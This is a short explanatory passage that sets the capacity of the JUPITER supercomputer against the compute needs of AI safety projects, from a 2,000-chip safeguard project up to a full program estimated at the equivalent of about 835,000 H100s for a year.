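Both sides are right, because JUPITER is large enough for some projects and too small for others. A safeguard project with 2,000 chips would use about 8% of it, and tests of Scientist AI's method on small models would also fit. But matching Grok 4's training compute would occupy the whole machine for 20 months. The middle estimate for a full program includes research compute equivalent to renting about 835,000 H100s for a year, or 35 machines the size of JUPITER.
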